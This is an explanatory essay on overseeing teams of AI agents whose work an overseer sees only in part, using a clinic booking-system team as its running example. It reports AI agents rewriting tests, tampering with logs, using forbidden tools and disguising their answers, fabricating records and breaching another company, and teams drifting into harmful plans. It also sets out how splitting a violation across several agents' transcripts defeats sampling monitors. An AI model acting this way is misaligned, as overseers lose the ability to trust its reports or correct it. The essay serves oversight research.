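# Overseeing organisations of AI agents that can be seen only in part and may act against their overseer

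## What is an AI organisation, and how much of it can an overseer see?

An AI organisation is a group of AI agents that have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text) running in a software loop. On each pass, the model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, and observes the result. Companies group agents for much the same reasons they hire more than one person. The agents can work in parallel and specialise, and none has to hold the whole job in its working memory.

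The overseer is the person, team or institution responsible for judging and correcting what the group does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes oversight as keeping enough visibility over agents' activity that the responsible humans can interpret it and intervene. This is difficult because overseers judge from less than the full record of what happened, which researchers call partial observability, and because some agents may choose their actions based on what the overseer will see. Each problem has its own remedies, but each also tends to make the remedies for the other less effective.

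### A team of five

The three conditions in the definition (roles, communication and a common goal) come from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The conditions exclude groups whose agents compete with one another, which are less common in practice. The common goal is the one the deployer assigned, but the definition doesn't guarantee that every agent pursues it, or pursues only that goal.

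One organisation that Shen and colleagues built was a software team in which a project manager split a requirements document into tickets, and coders worked on a shared codebase and approved one another's work. The running example is a variant in which a planner, three coders and a reviewer, all AI agents, build an online booking system for a clinic. The planner writes the tickets. One coder builds the calendar, one the payments and one the reminder emails, and the reviewer approves their work or sends it back. The overseer, an employee of the firm that runs the team, sees the finished system and its test results.

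Software is the realistic choice here. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that few firms deliberately connect agents into coordinated systems. Coding was the exception, because commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

### What there is to look at

Outputs, here the booking system and its test results, are the easiest evidence to read but the least informative. A passing test shows only that the test passed, not what a coder did to make it pass.

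The next kind of record is the messages between agents, which include tickets, requests for approval and the reviewer's comments. These may not capture all communication because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents that share a file system can affect one another through what they leave in it, without sending a message. Tool logs show more, because they list the commands an agent ran and the files it opened. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms log the full chain of actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs, and also what each agent inferred from the material it received.

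Current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading this text has been effective for catching misbehaviour, but warn that its usefulness may be fragile as training methods change and models grow. The text also does not have to match the strategy the model then follows.

The last layer is the model's internals, the numerical activations inside the network while it computes. Being able to inspect them is called white-box access. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic white-box monitor that detected a model's awareness of its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A firm that rents its model over the internet usually has no white-box access, so the clinic team's overseer may be unable to inspect the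 internals.

### Four ways of going unseen

An overseer with all this evidence on disk could still miss some of what the team did. Behaviour can go unseen in four ways, and fixing one can make another worse.

Sometimes no record exists, or none reaches the overseer. A coding agent might try three designs in a temporary folder and delete two, leaving only the saved file in the log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that people who rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs up or down do not see the web pages it read to produce them. More logging helps, but it uses storage and can reduce privacy.

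The second problem is that there is too much for anyone to read, and more logging does not solve it. Agents work faster than people, and the volume of actions and messages grows with the number of agents. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers under that load start to over-trust automated results and approve requests by reflex. They call this oversight saturation and note that it can go on unnoticed long before reviewers miss any particular failure.

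Third, someone may read the record but not understand it, or be unable to trace the behaviour to an agent. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026; according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff judged that the evaluation could continue. Reid and colleagues distinguish three problems with tracing: records too fragmentary to reconstruct, complete records in which the decisive step is hard to find, and harms that have no decisive step because they arose from many individually reasonable actions. For example, if the calendar coder stores appointments in local time and the reminder coder assumes universal time, patients get their emails at the wrong hour even though neither coder broke the terms of its ticket.

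Finally, the record may be false. For example, a coder may report in a ticket that it ran the full test suite when it had run no tests. Unlike the other three ways, deliberate falsification requires an adversary, but a false record does not by itself prove that there was one. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the others took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues treat this as an error that spread and became entrenched. The July incident looks different, because Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation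 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to get cheats past the scorer.

The two kinds of false record can look the same to the overseer. Either way, she needs some evidence the agents could not have written themselves.

### Notation

A little notation makes the later arguments shorter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, write τ for an agent's trajectory:

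τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …)

Here each s is a state of the world and each a is the action that the agent took in it, up to a final state. The trajectory covers everything the agent did, received and caused, whether or not anyone recorded it. An observation function O turns the trajectory into the overseer's evidence o:

o = O(τ)

The transcript is the stored record. It usually contains less than τ, because logging is incomplete, and more than o, because nobody reads all of it.

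Different trajectories can produce the same evidence under O. Suppose that in run τ the payments coder finds out why the refund test fails and repairs the fault, while in run τ′ it rewrites the test so that the test passes. Unless the overseer tries a refund, O(τ) = O(τ′), so any rule that judges by o alone must give both runs the same mark.

Li and colleagues define this for a single acting agent. For the team of five, write τ₁ to τ₅ for the agents' trajectories and m for the messages between them:

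o = O(τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, τ₄, τ₅, m)

The trajectories of senders and receivers already contain the messages, but writing the messages separately makes it clear whether the overseer sees them. In the running example, she does not. The function must also apply to the whole group at once, because some facts, such as the clash over time zones, depend on how two trajectories relate.

Missing records and unread records both shrink o. Misunderstanding leaves o unchanged but distorts what the overseer concludes from it. Lang and colleagues model this conclusion as a belief about what happened, given the observations. Their model excludes a system that manages someone's assets and simply assures the owner that they are growing, because observations depend on the state of the world and never directly on the agent's actions. Li and colleagues let O take actions as inputs too, so their model can include agents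 that write their own evidence.

### What counts as adversarial

Adversarial behaviour here means choosing actions by taking into account what the overseer will see, in order to gain something the overseer would refuse. Behaviour can meet this definition without any hatred of the overseer or any plan that outlasts the task. Reid and colleagues caution that words such as "plan" and "collude", when applied to AI agents, describe patterns of behaviour and do not imply human-like intent.

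Much of the worry about deceptive AI has concerned scheming, in which a model behaves well for now because that serves a long-term goal of its own. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts the schemer with a model whose only goal is a high reward on the current episode, roughly the stretch of work that a single reward covers. This second motive is enough for the payments coder to rewrite the refund test, because its reward depends on o and altering the test is the easiest way to improve o.

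Experimental evidence suggests that some models act on beliefs about their grader. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. The choice of documents strongly affected whether the late checkpoint kept its promise, but had little effect on the early one. The method does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else, but an overseer often does not need to know.

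Related behaviour is common in finished models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a May 2026 paper, reports that every frontier model tested exploited flaws in task specifications, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. A low rate on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a 2026 survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

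Not all of this is adversarial in the sense above. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can skip difficult tests out of a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about who is grading. The product is just as broken, but a habit like this does not adapt to avoid detection when the overseer changes what she checks.

### Four cases

Combining the two difficulties gives four cases, though real teams fall somewhere between them. The table lists what an overseer can rely on in each.

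| | Cooperative agents | Adversarial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full view | The record and the agents' own explanations of it | The record, as far as the overseer understands it |
| Partial view | Random samples, and honest answers to questions | Evidence the agents could not shape, and limits on what they can do |

Cooperation alone does not make agents safe. Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents served business goals better than a single agent but followed their developer's rules of conduct less closely, even without an adversary. When agents cooperate, though, the gaps in the overseer's view arise by accident. If a careless coder botches one ticket in ten, an overseer who reads 20 tickets at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one bad one (1 − 0.9²⁰), and she can then ask the coder what else went wrong.

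The coder might also cut corners on purpose. If it can predict which tickets she will read, she has no chance of catching it, however many she reads. Random sampling still works if the coder can't predict her choices, but only for work that appears in the tickets, and only if the tickets are true. She also learns little from her follow-up question, because the answer comes from the agent she suspects.

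Agents cannot hide misconduct from an overseer with a full view, but their good conduct under that view is only weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues observe that an aligned model and one that only seeks reward can look identical while a grader is watching. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), locates the reward-seeking model's failure where oversight is absent, imperfect or without leverage.

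The bottom right-hand cell is the hard case, and research funders recognise this. *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a funding page from the Cooperative AI Foundation, invites work on detecting collusion, tracing failures to particular agents and controlling groups of agents. It requires that the methods work under partial observability.

### The company in the middle

The employee who oversees the clinic team works for a firm, and the firm answers to people outside it: the clinic, auditors, perhaps a regulator. To the agents the firm is an overseer. To the outsiders it is the thing to oversee, and much of what they learn passes through its hands. If the firm has evidence o, an outsider who depends on the firm's disclosures has only

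o′ = O′(o)

where O′ stands for whatever the firm passes on. Each of the four ways of going unseen can recur at this second layer, and a firm, like an agent, may have reasons to care what its overseers see. It can also narrow the view quite openly. After the Hugging Face breach OpenAI asked two outside research organisations to analyse its agents' conduct, but only for July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alert of June 27 fell outside that window.

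## Why does judging by partial evidence reward deception?

The clinic team's overseer gives the payments coder the same mark whether it repaired the refund fault or rewrote the test. The harm goes beyond a gap in her knowledge, because developers train models on such marks and firms use them to decide which agents to keep. Behaviour that earns good marks therefore becomes more common, even when she would have refused it had she seen it.

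Lang and colleagues formalised the problem in 2024 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. A person picks the better attempt from each pair the model produces. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and further training adjusts the assistant to raise the scores the reward model gives it. Earlier theory had assumed that the person sees everything in each attempt. Lang and colleagues asked what behaviour the training favours when the person sees only part of each attempt.

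### Two scores for the same policy

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Its true return, J, is the average value of the trajectories it produces, measured by what the overseer cares about. Its observed return, J_obs, is the average score she would give those trajectories from the evidence she has. Each score is the trajectory's expected value under her belief about what happened. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

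The difference between the two returns is the evaluation error, a term from Li and colleagues, who build a game between an agent and a monitor on top of it:

Δ = J_obs − J

A policy with positive Δ looks better than it is. Now compare an honest policy h with a concealing policy c that is worse in truth but scores at least as well. Since J_obs is just J + Δ, the comparison of scores reads J(c) + Δ(c) ≥ J(h) + Δ(h), and moving terms across gives

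Δ(c) − Δ(h) ≥ J(h) − J(c)

So the overseer can prefer the worse policy only if it overrates that policy, relative to the better one, by at least the difference in their real value.

| Policy | J | J_obs | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Concealing | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The concealing policy scores 9 in the evaluation and the honest policy scores 8. An overseer who switches from the honest policy to the concealing one therefore sees an improvement of 1 point but actually loses 4, because the evaluation error favours the concealing policy by 5 points.

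### Inflation and overjustification

The honest policy in the table has a negative error because the overseer doesn't see some of its good work. A rival can therefore gain either by looking better than it is or by making sure the overseer sees all of its good work. Lang and colleagues separate the two by splitting Δ into the overseer's average overestimate and average underestimate of a policy's trajectories.

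A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if the person judging it overestimates it more than the reference policy and it has a higher J_obs. In the paper's example, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the agent may never have tried, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure. If the person gives too little weight to the second possibility, training favours hiding the failure. The payments coder would show the same behaviour if it made failed refunds produce no error, so that the overseer saw a clean log and assumed that patients were getting their money back.

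Overjustification is the less obvious failure. The overseer underestimates the policy's return by less than she underestimates the reference policy's, but the policy's true return is lower. The name comes from a psychological effect in which people come to depend on outside rewards to keep working. Suppose the reminder coder's emails go out correctly but leave no trace in what the overseer reads. The coder could spend half its budget on a long illustrated report proving that the emails work, and never handle cancelled appointments. The report gives her accurate information she didn't have before, but the clinic ends up with a worse system.

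An overseer can't avoid both failures by always trusting a quiet log or always distrusting it. In the suppressed-errors example, she trusts a quiet log too much. But in Lang and colleagues' example of overjustification, a successful installation normally produces a quiet log, and if she distrusts it, the agent learns to fill the log with detail she would rather not read.

Their main theorem is that if the policy RLHF favours is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not one that RLHF favours, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The concealing policy in the table may well show both. If the overseer never overrates the honest policy and never underrates the concealing one, then 3 of the 5 points come from inflation and 2 from the underestimation that the concealing policy avoids.

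### Why more training makes it worse

A more careful overseer or more feedback may not fix this. Suppose the payments coder has three options. It can leave the refund fault alone, in which case the test fails. It can rewrite the test so that it always passes. Or it can attempt a repair, which works 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the test failing. The overseer wants the repair, but she sees only whether the test passes.

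No way of scoring passes and fails gets her what she wants. If a pass scores higher, the coder does best by rewriting the test, which always gets a pass, while the repair sometimes fails. If a fail scores higher, the coder does best by leaving the fault alone. If they score the same, the scores give the coder no reason to choose one over the other. Lang and colleagues prove this with an abstract example that has the same structure, and the result holds even for an evaluator with unlimited patience and data. More feedback would average out random mistakes, but it can't correct this one because it is the same every time.

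Longer training then adds to the harm, because it raises the sum J + Δ regardless of which part grows. Early on, a coder may raise its score mostly by getting better at the job. As real improvements become harder to find, an easy way of looking good becomes relatively more attractive, and once a few such attempts have scored well, training makes them more frequent. On tasks where honest work is also the surest way to produce good-looking evidence, though, more training against the same partial view does no harm.

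The overseer's beliefs also go out of date. She may have learned, correctly, that a passing refund test usually meant working refunds, but training the agent on her marks changes how often that is true. Lang and colleagues prove that the evaluation error would vanish for an evaluator who knew the exact policy, understood its environment and updated her beliefs perfectly. Such an evaluator could even score the policy correctly without observing anything, because she could work out its average result in advance. They call this case unrealistic, and it is, because the agent's policy is what the overseer is trying to learn about.

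### When does it help to model what the evaluator believes?

Judging by partial evidence rewards deception partly because the reward model treats the person's choices as judgments of everything that happened, even though she saw only some of it. A training system could interpret her choices more accurately if it had information about what she saw and what she inferred from it.

How much this helps depends on what her feedback can reveal. Suppose the overseer believes that a passing test means a real repair with probability 0.8 and a rewritten test with probability 0.2, and she gives a pass 8 points. That score is consistent with valuing a repair at 10 and a rewritten test at 0, but also with valuing them at 5 and 20, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. If no other comparison separates the two possibilities, the system can't determine whether she prefers repairs or rewritten tests. Lang and colleagues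 call what her feedback leaves undetermined the ambiguity, and show that it persists in their suppressed-errors example but disappears in the one with the overlong log.

They tested the idea on four configurations of these two examples, using a simulated person whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The version that accounted for the person's beliefs found the best policy in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because ambiguity remained there too. Without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But some of the values consistent with ambiguous feedback lead to even worse behaviour than ignoring the person's beliefs.

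Outside a simulation, somebody has to find out what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody holds probabilities over every possible history of a codebase, so they suggest modelling her beliefs about the features that matter to her. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a model of that kind. For cases where the evaluator lacks data but understands what she sees as well as the model does, it also proposes the simpler method of showing the reward model only what she saw. The reward model then can't attribute her approval to steps she didn't know about, though those steps stay hidden. Li and colleagues object that belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to agents that work in free-form language.

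Another approach is to give the evaluator better evidence before it judges. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator judges an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. The clinic's overseer would then catch the rewritten test, provided the simulation included a patient asking for a refund. Economists, who call unseen choices hidden action, work on the agent's incentives instead, designing payments that make concealment unprofitable.

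### Hiding things for the overseer's benefit

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an agent can hide information from its overseer even when both want the same thing. Their model has one person and one AI assistant, who share exactly the same goal. Only the person knows the details of that goal, so the assistant must learn what she wants, and each of them sees only part of the world. The assistant's action counts as observation interference if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative signal.

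A well-meaning assistant often reveals its own failures, whereas an agent trained by RLHF might have learned to hide them. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. A person must then decide whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which scores 0. If she has a log, she can run it only after a successful installation and score 0.5 on average, so the assistant turns logging on.

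In other conditions, the best assistant does interfere. Suppose a person is choosing one of ten versions of a software package from a list. The assistant knows which versions work with the rest of her system but can't tell her, and can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that an equally good solution without interference always exists if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can send her messages without limit or penalty.

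If she knows the assistant's policy, she can learn more from a shortened list than from the full one, because she can infer exactly which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which applies to whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal solution that avoids it. They also show that a person who knows the policy can keep her beliefs accurate on average, even while the assistant interferes. She is less certain than she could be but isn't systematically misled, so they avoid the word "deception".

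A second motive for deception arises when the assistant needs to learn what the person likes and she picks the best option in front of her each time. For example, she may care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processing, but if none of today's machines are, her choice will reveal nothing about that preference. If the assistant makes one of them appear to be a graphics machine, it can learn the preference from her choice and use it when scheduling her later jobs. It deceives her to serve her better, and would not need to if the two could communicate freely with each other.

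Human error creates a third motive, even when neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues describe a person choosing between two settings of a command. One is worthless, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. She can learn which setting is better and by how much from the full manual, but only which is better from a short summary. With the summary, she therefore values the better setting at the average, 4. They assume she makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. At one level of error, their formula gives an expected result of about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual gives a lower result because she sometimes learns that the difference is only 1 point, and then she often picks the wrong setting.

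A simulation also tested a choice among five products, with 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant knew nothing the person didn't, each product it hid made the result worse. As the assistant knew more, hiding more products became worthwhile, but only up to a limit, because the person could no longer use what she knew about a hidden product. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid as many products as it could, in effect making the choice for her.

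For the clinic's overseer, this means that a missing entry is a reason to ask questions but not proof of bad intent. A planner might drop forty duplicate warnings from its progress report because she makes mistakes when she has too much to read. It helps to ask whether the planner had an easy way to tell her what it left out. The agents on her team can write messages, so "there was no other way to let you know" is a weak excuse. It still has some force, because messages take time to read and, as Emmons and colleagues note, an assistant and a person may misunderstand each other. The planner's ability to send a message also neither excuses its motive of sparing her the extra reading nor rules that motive out.

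### What holds for models that people actually train?

Emmons and colleagues prove their results for optimal pairs of policies, or for an assistant that responds as well as possible to a particular kind of person. Computing such policies is intractable in general, and the experiments involved no human subjects. They show that benign interference is possible but do not estimate how common it is.

The main theorem of Lang and colleagues also needs idealised conditions. It concerns fully optimal policies and assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence. It also assumes that the larger the difference a person sees between two attempts, the more likely she is to pick the one she thinks better. But a lemma in its proof applies to any two policies where one has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other. The inequality behind the lemma requires only subtraction, so it holds for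 half-trained models, careless evaluators and noisy evidence. If a later version of a coding model earns better marks than an earlier one and does worse work, the evaluation error must have moved in its favour by at least the difference in marks. The inequality can't establish how often training produces such a version, or whether the model represents its evaluator at all.

The best-known experiment with people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), is now in doubt. Participants had three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long stories and to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs.

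In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, and the reward model saw none of the story. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. After they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training.

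Restoring the cuts while keeping the newer model left accuracy close to chance, but accuracy didn't fall as it had in the original study. So the cuts explain why the model learned so little, but they may not explain all of the original result. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the experiments and used no human judges. The original team told them it had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators face the same problem. Neither side disputes the incentive itself, and Chandna and colleagues say it has already led commercial systems trained on users' reactions to mislead people.

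The theory assumes that the agent knows more than its judge, and neither version of the experiment quite matches this. In the original, neither the model nor its judge had the story, so the model could rarely succeed honestly. Honesty was rewarded in the corrected run, where both had the story.

Li and colleagues tested a closer case. In one of their tasks, small language models answered factual questions by searching, but also had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The reward depended only on task success, not on how the agent achieved it. Before training, the three models used the tool in fewer than 1% of cases. After training, they used it in at least 99.7%, and the share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero.

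The paper's own figures don't support its claim that such training pushed deception to nearly 100% on every task. In role-played conversations in which the agent had something to hide, the largest model's deception rate fell from 69.0% to 30.9%. In a shopping task, all three models used restricted tools less often per episode after training. Even in the search task, the models passed off the forbidden answers as ordinary search results in only about 5% to 15% of cases. That may be because nobody was checking the tool logs, so disguising the answers would have earned no extra reward.

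## Why is a group of agents harder to oversee than one?

The theory so far has involved one agent and one evaluator. The clinic's overseer has five agents, so she has more to read. A team can also break rules that each member would keep if it worked alone, even when no agent is hiding anything. If some agents are hiding things, the evidence may be scattered across several transcripts, and the agents she asks about it may all give the same wrong answer.

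### The same model, alone and in a team

Shen and colleagues compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In each of their 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with the developer's rules of conduct. The experiments covered five models, three organisational structures and 90 sampled team configurations. The most detailed results are for Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model that newer models have since surpassed.

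Ten of the tasks were set in a consultancy, where a client asked for a plan, such as a way for a regional bank to earn more from consumer loans. The researchers based each request on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person for such conduct. In the team version, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent got the same list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing, so role-play is less likely to explain the difference.

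AI graders scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on what the paper calls ethics, meaning adherence to the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude models should behave. One agent working alone, when asked about the bank's loans, refused to target the most profitable borrowers, who were often poor, and proposed a financial literacy programme instead. Its proposal scored 7 on ethics and 2 on business. One team proposed finding zip codes where household incomes fell below $45,000 and selling people there loans that would be refinanced every 18 months. Its proposal scored 2.5 on ethics and 5.5 on business.

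Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than groups did. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals score very highly on ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain about 22% of the original gap.

The AI graders might have given higher scores just for cautious wording. To check, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals, without knowing what had produced them, by what would happen if a company followed the plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was somewhat smaller with human raters, but still large. The raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so the check doesn't measure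 how closely raters would agree.

### How a team loses a rule

The other two tasks were software projects. One was to build a system that recommends 50 news articles and attracts as many views as possible while limiting misinformation. The researchers had arranged for false articles to draw more views. In one run, a single agent wrote code that lowered an article's rank if it looked false, and 20% of its recommendations were misinformation. In the team's run, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that moved suspicious articles up the list. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, which drew about 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

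An overseer who read only the documentation would have had no reason to worry, and the agent that wrote it may have believed it was accurate. Shen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the division of labour, because neither agent could see enough of the other's work to notice it.

The same pattern appeared in other transcripts. When a manager splits a job into pieces, a rule left out of the instructions for one piece tends to be lost from that part of the work. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to web searches or financial projections did their part without considering them. In the news task, most single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards (30 of 50 runs), whereas most teams relied on a language model alone (37 of 50). Restricting each agent to what its role requires is a common security measure, but here it also removed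 the context an agent needed to object.

Some agents objected, but it made little difference. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them. Other agents tried to help by adding caveats to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. In the bank proposal, for example, they added a scheme for documenting compliance, which made the plan easier to defend but did nothing for the borrowers. A human overseer skimming for signs of ethical concern might find such a passage reassuring.

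Agents can review one another's work, as the clinic team does, but this review can fail. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket. One agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though the reviewing agent had itself built a more balanced ranking system. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even lead agents to check their own work less, because each can leave the problem to someone else. Their paper's list of contributions includes experiments in which simple review failed to close the gap, but the paper gives no results for them. The transcripts show how review can fail, but not how often it does or whether reviewers with better instructions would do better.

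### How general is the effect?

Shen and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 4.5, whose developer had evaluated it specifically for safety as an agent, to test whether a better-behaved model would produce a better-behaved team. The table shows how much the ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when a team replaced a single agent.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
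| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Intensive-care treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams on the consultancy and intensive-care tasks. On the news task, it improved both by the same amount, so the gap did not change. In two consultancy scenarios, a few Opus 4.5 teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores, which the average does not show.

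Two OpenAI models showed no general gap between teams and single agents. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, so its teams barely functioned. These models weren't trained on Anthropic's constitution, and when the researchers graded them against OpenAI's published rules, teams did worse in only some scenarios.

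The team's structure mattered less than the model. Across the 90 sampled consultancies, which had between 3 and 16 agents, changing who reported to whom had only small effects. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a larger effect. Adding even a few such agents to a well-behaved team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in business value.

Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases exist where a model follows its developer's rules alone but breaks them in a team. They built every task around a conflict between profit and conduct, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. They also allow that other ways of organising agents might improve behaviour. Much of the clinic team's work involves no such conflict, but one would arise if, say, the planner asked for fewer refunds. Testing each agent alone could miss what the team would do in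 that case.

### What changes as the group grows

Testing the whole team avoids this problem only if the test uses the right number of agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied group size with a game much simpler than any real job. At each step, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and play continues until nearly all agents use the same word or time runs out.

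An agent with no memory of past rounds could lean towards one word, but the group's consensus often didn't reflect that leaning. Groups sometimes strengthened it, sometimes developed a preference when individual agents had none, and sometimes settled on the word that individual agents favoured less. When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents from four model families had almost identical leanings, but groups of Qwen and Phi models converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama models on "his".

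Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations reached the favoured word in about 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the result, because agents copy what has worked. In a large group the luck averages out, and a slight tendency towards one word decides it. The size at which outcomes became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, the group overturned the individual preference only when it had at least six members.

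Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a difference between what individuals prefer and what their group settles on, not a breach of human rules. Each population consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers simulated the agents in large populations from the models' measured word probabilities. The game has no managers, tickets or shared files. In Shen and colleagues' software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all scored lower on ethics than single agents, but larger teams did not clearly score lower than smaller ones. The effect of group size may therefore be weaker in real work, or appear at different sizes. Even so, a firm that tests a team of five agents and then deploys fifty can't assume that the result carries over.

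In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found that developers rarely run such tests. Apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, he found only one evaluation involving several agents, a simulated business competition, in the system cards that developers publish with their models.

### When the evidence is spread over several transcripts

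Nobody in these experiments was trying to hide from an overseer. An agent that was could make use of the same division of labour.

Suppose the clinic's payments coder writes patients' names to a temporary log, the calendar coder gives the reminder service access to that log, and the reminder coder connects the service to an outside email company. Each step has an innocent explanation, but together they send patients' names to the email company, and the overseer can see this only if she reads all three transcripts and works out how the steps combine.

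If she reads each transcript with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that she reads all three is

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

If any one of the three would reveal the violation by itself, she misses it only when she reads none of them. Her chance of seeing it is then

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%

She reads the same amount in both cases. To have an even chance of catching the violation that takes three transcripts to detect, she would have to read about 79% of everything, compared with 21% for the one that any of the three transcripts reveals. Repeating the violation would not expose the agents quickly either, because her chance of catching it is only 0.8% each time. They could repeat it 86 times before her chance of having seen it at least once reached 50%.

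The calculation assumes that the agents can't predict or influence what she reads, and that she recognises the violation once she has all three transcripts. Both assumptions raise her chance of catching it. The calculation also assumes a single reader. If two people each read 10% and never share what they read, the chance that either has all three transcripts falls to 0.2%.

She can do better by sampling whole jobs instead of single transcripts. If she picks 20% of jobs and reads every transcript from each, she has a 20% chance of seeing all three parts of a violation that stays within one job. But her chance of catching the simpler kind falls from 49% to 20%, and she gains little against agents that spread their steps over several jobs. Anderson points out that monitoring agents one at a time can miss harm divided among them, however carefully the monitor follows each one.

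### How many witnesses does an overseer need?

The overseer could ask the agents what happened and believe the majority, instead of reading more. Engineers have studied a similar problem in secure state estimation, where they try to work out the condition of a physical system, such as a power grid, from its sensors when an attacker controls some of them.

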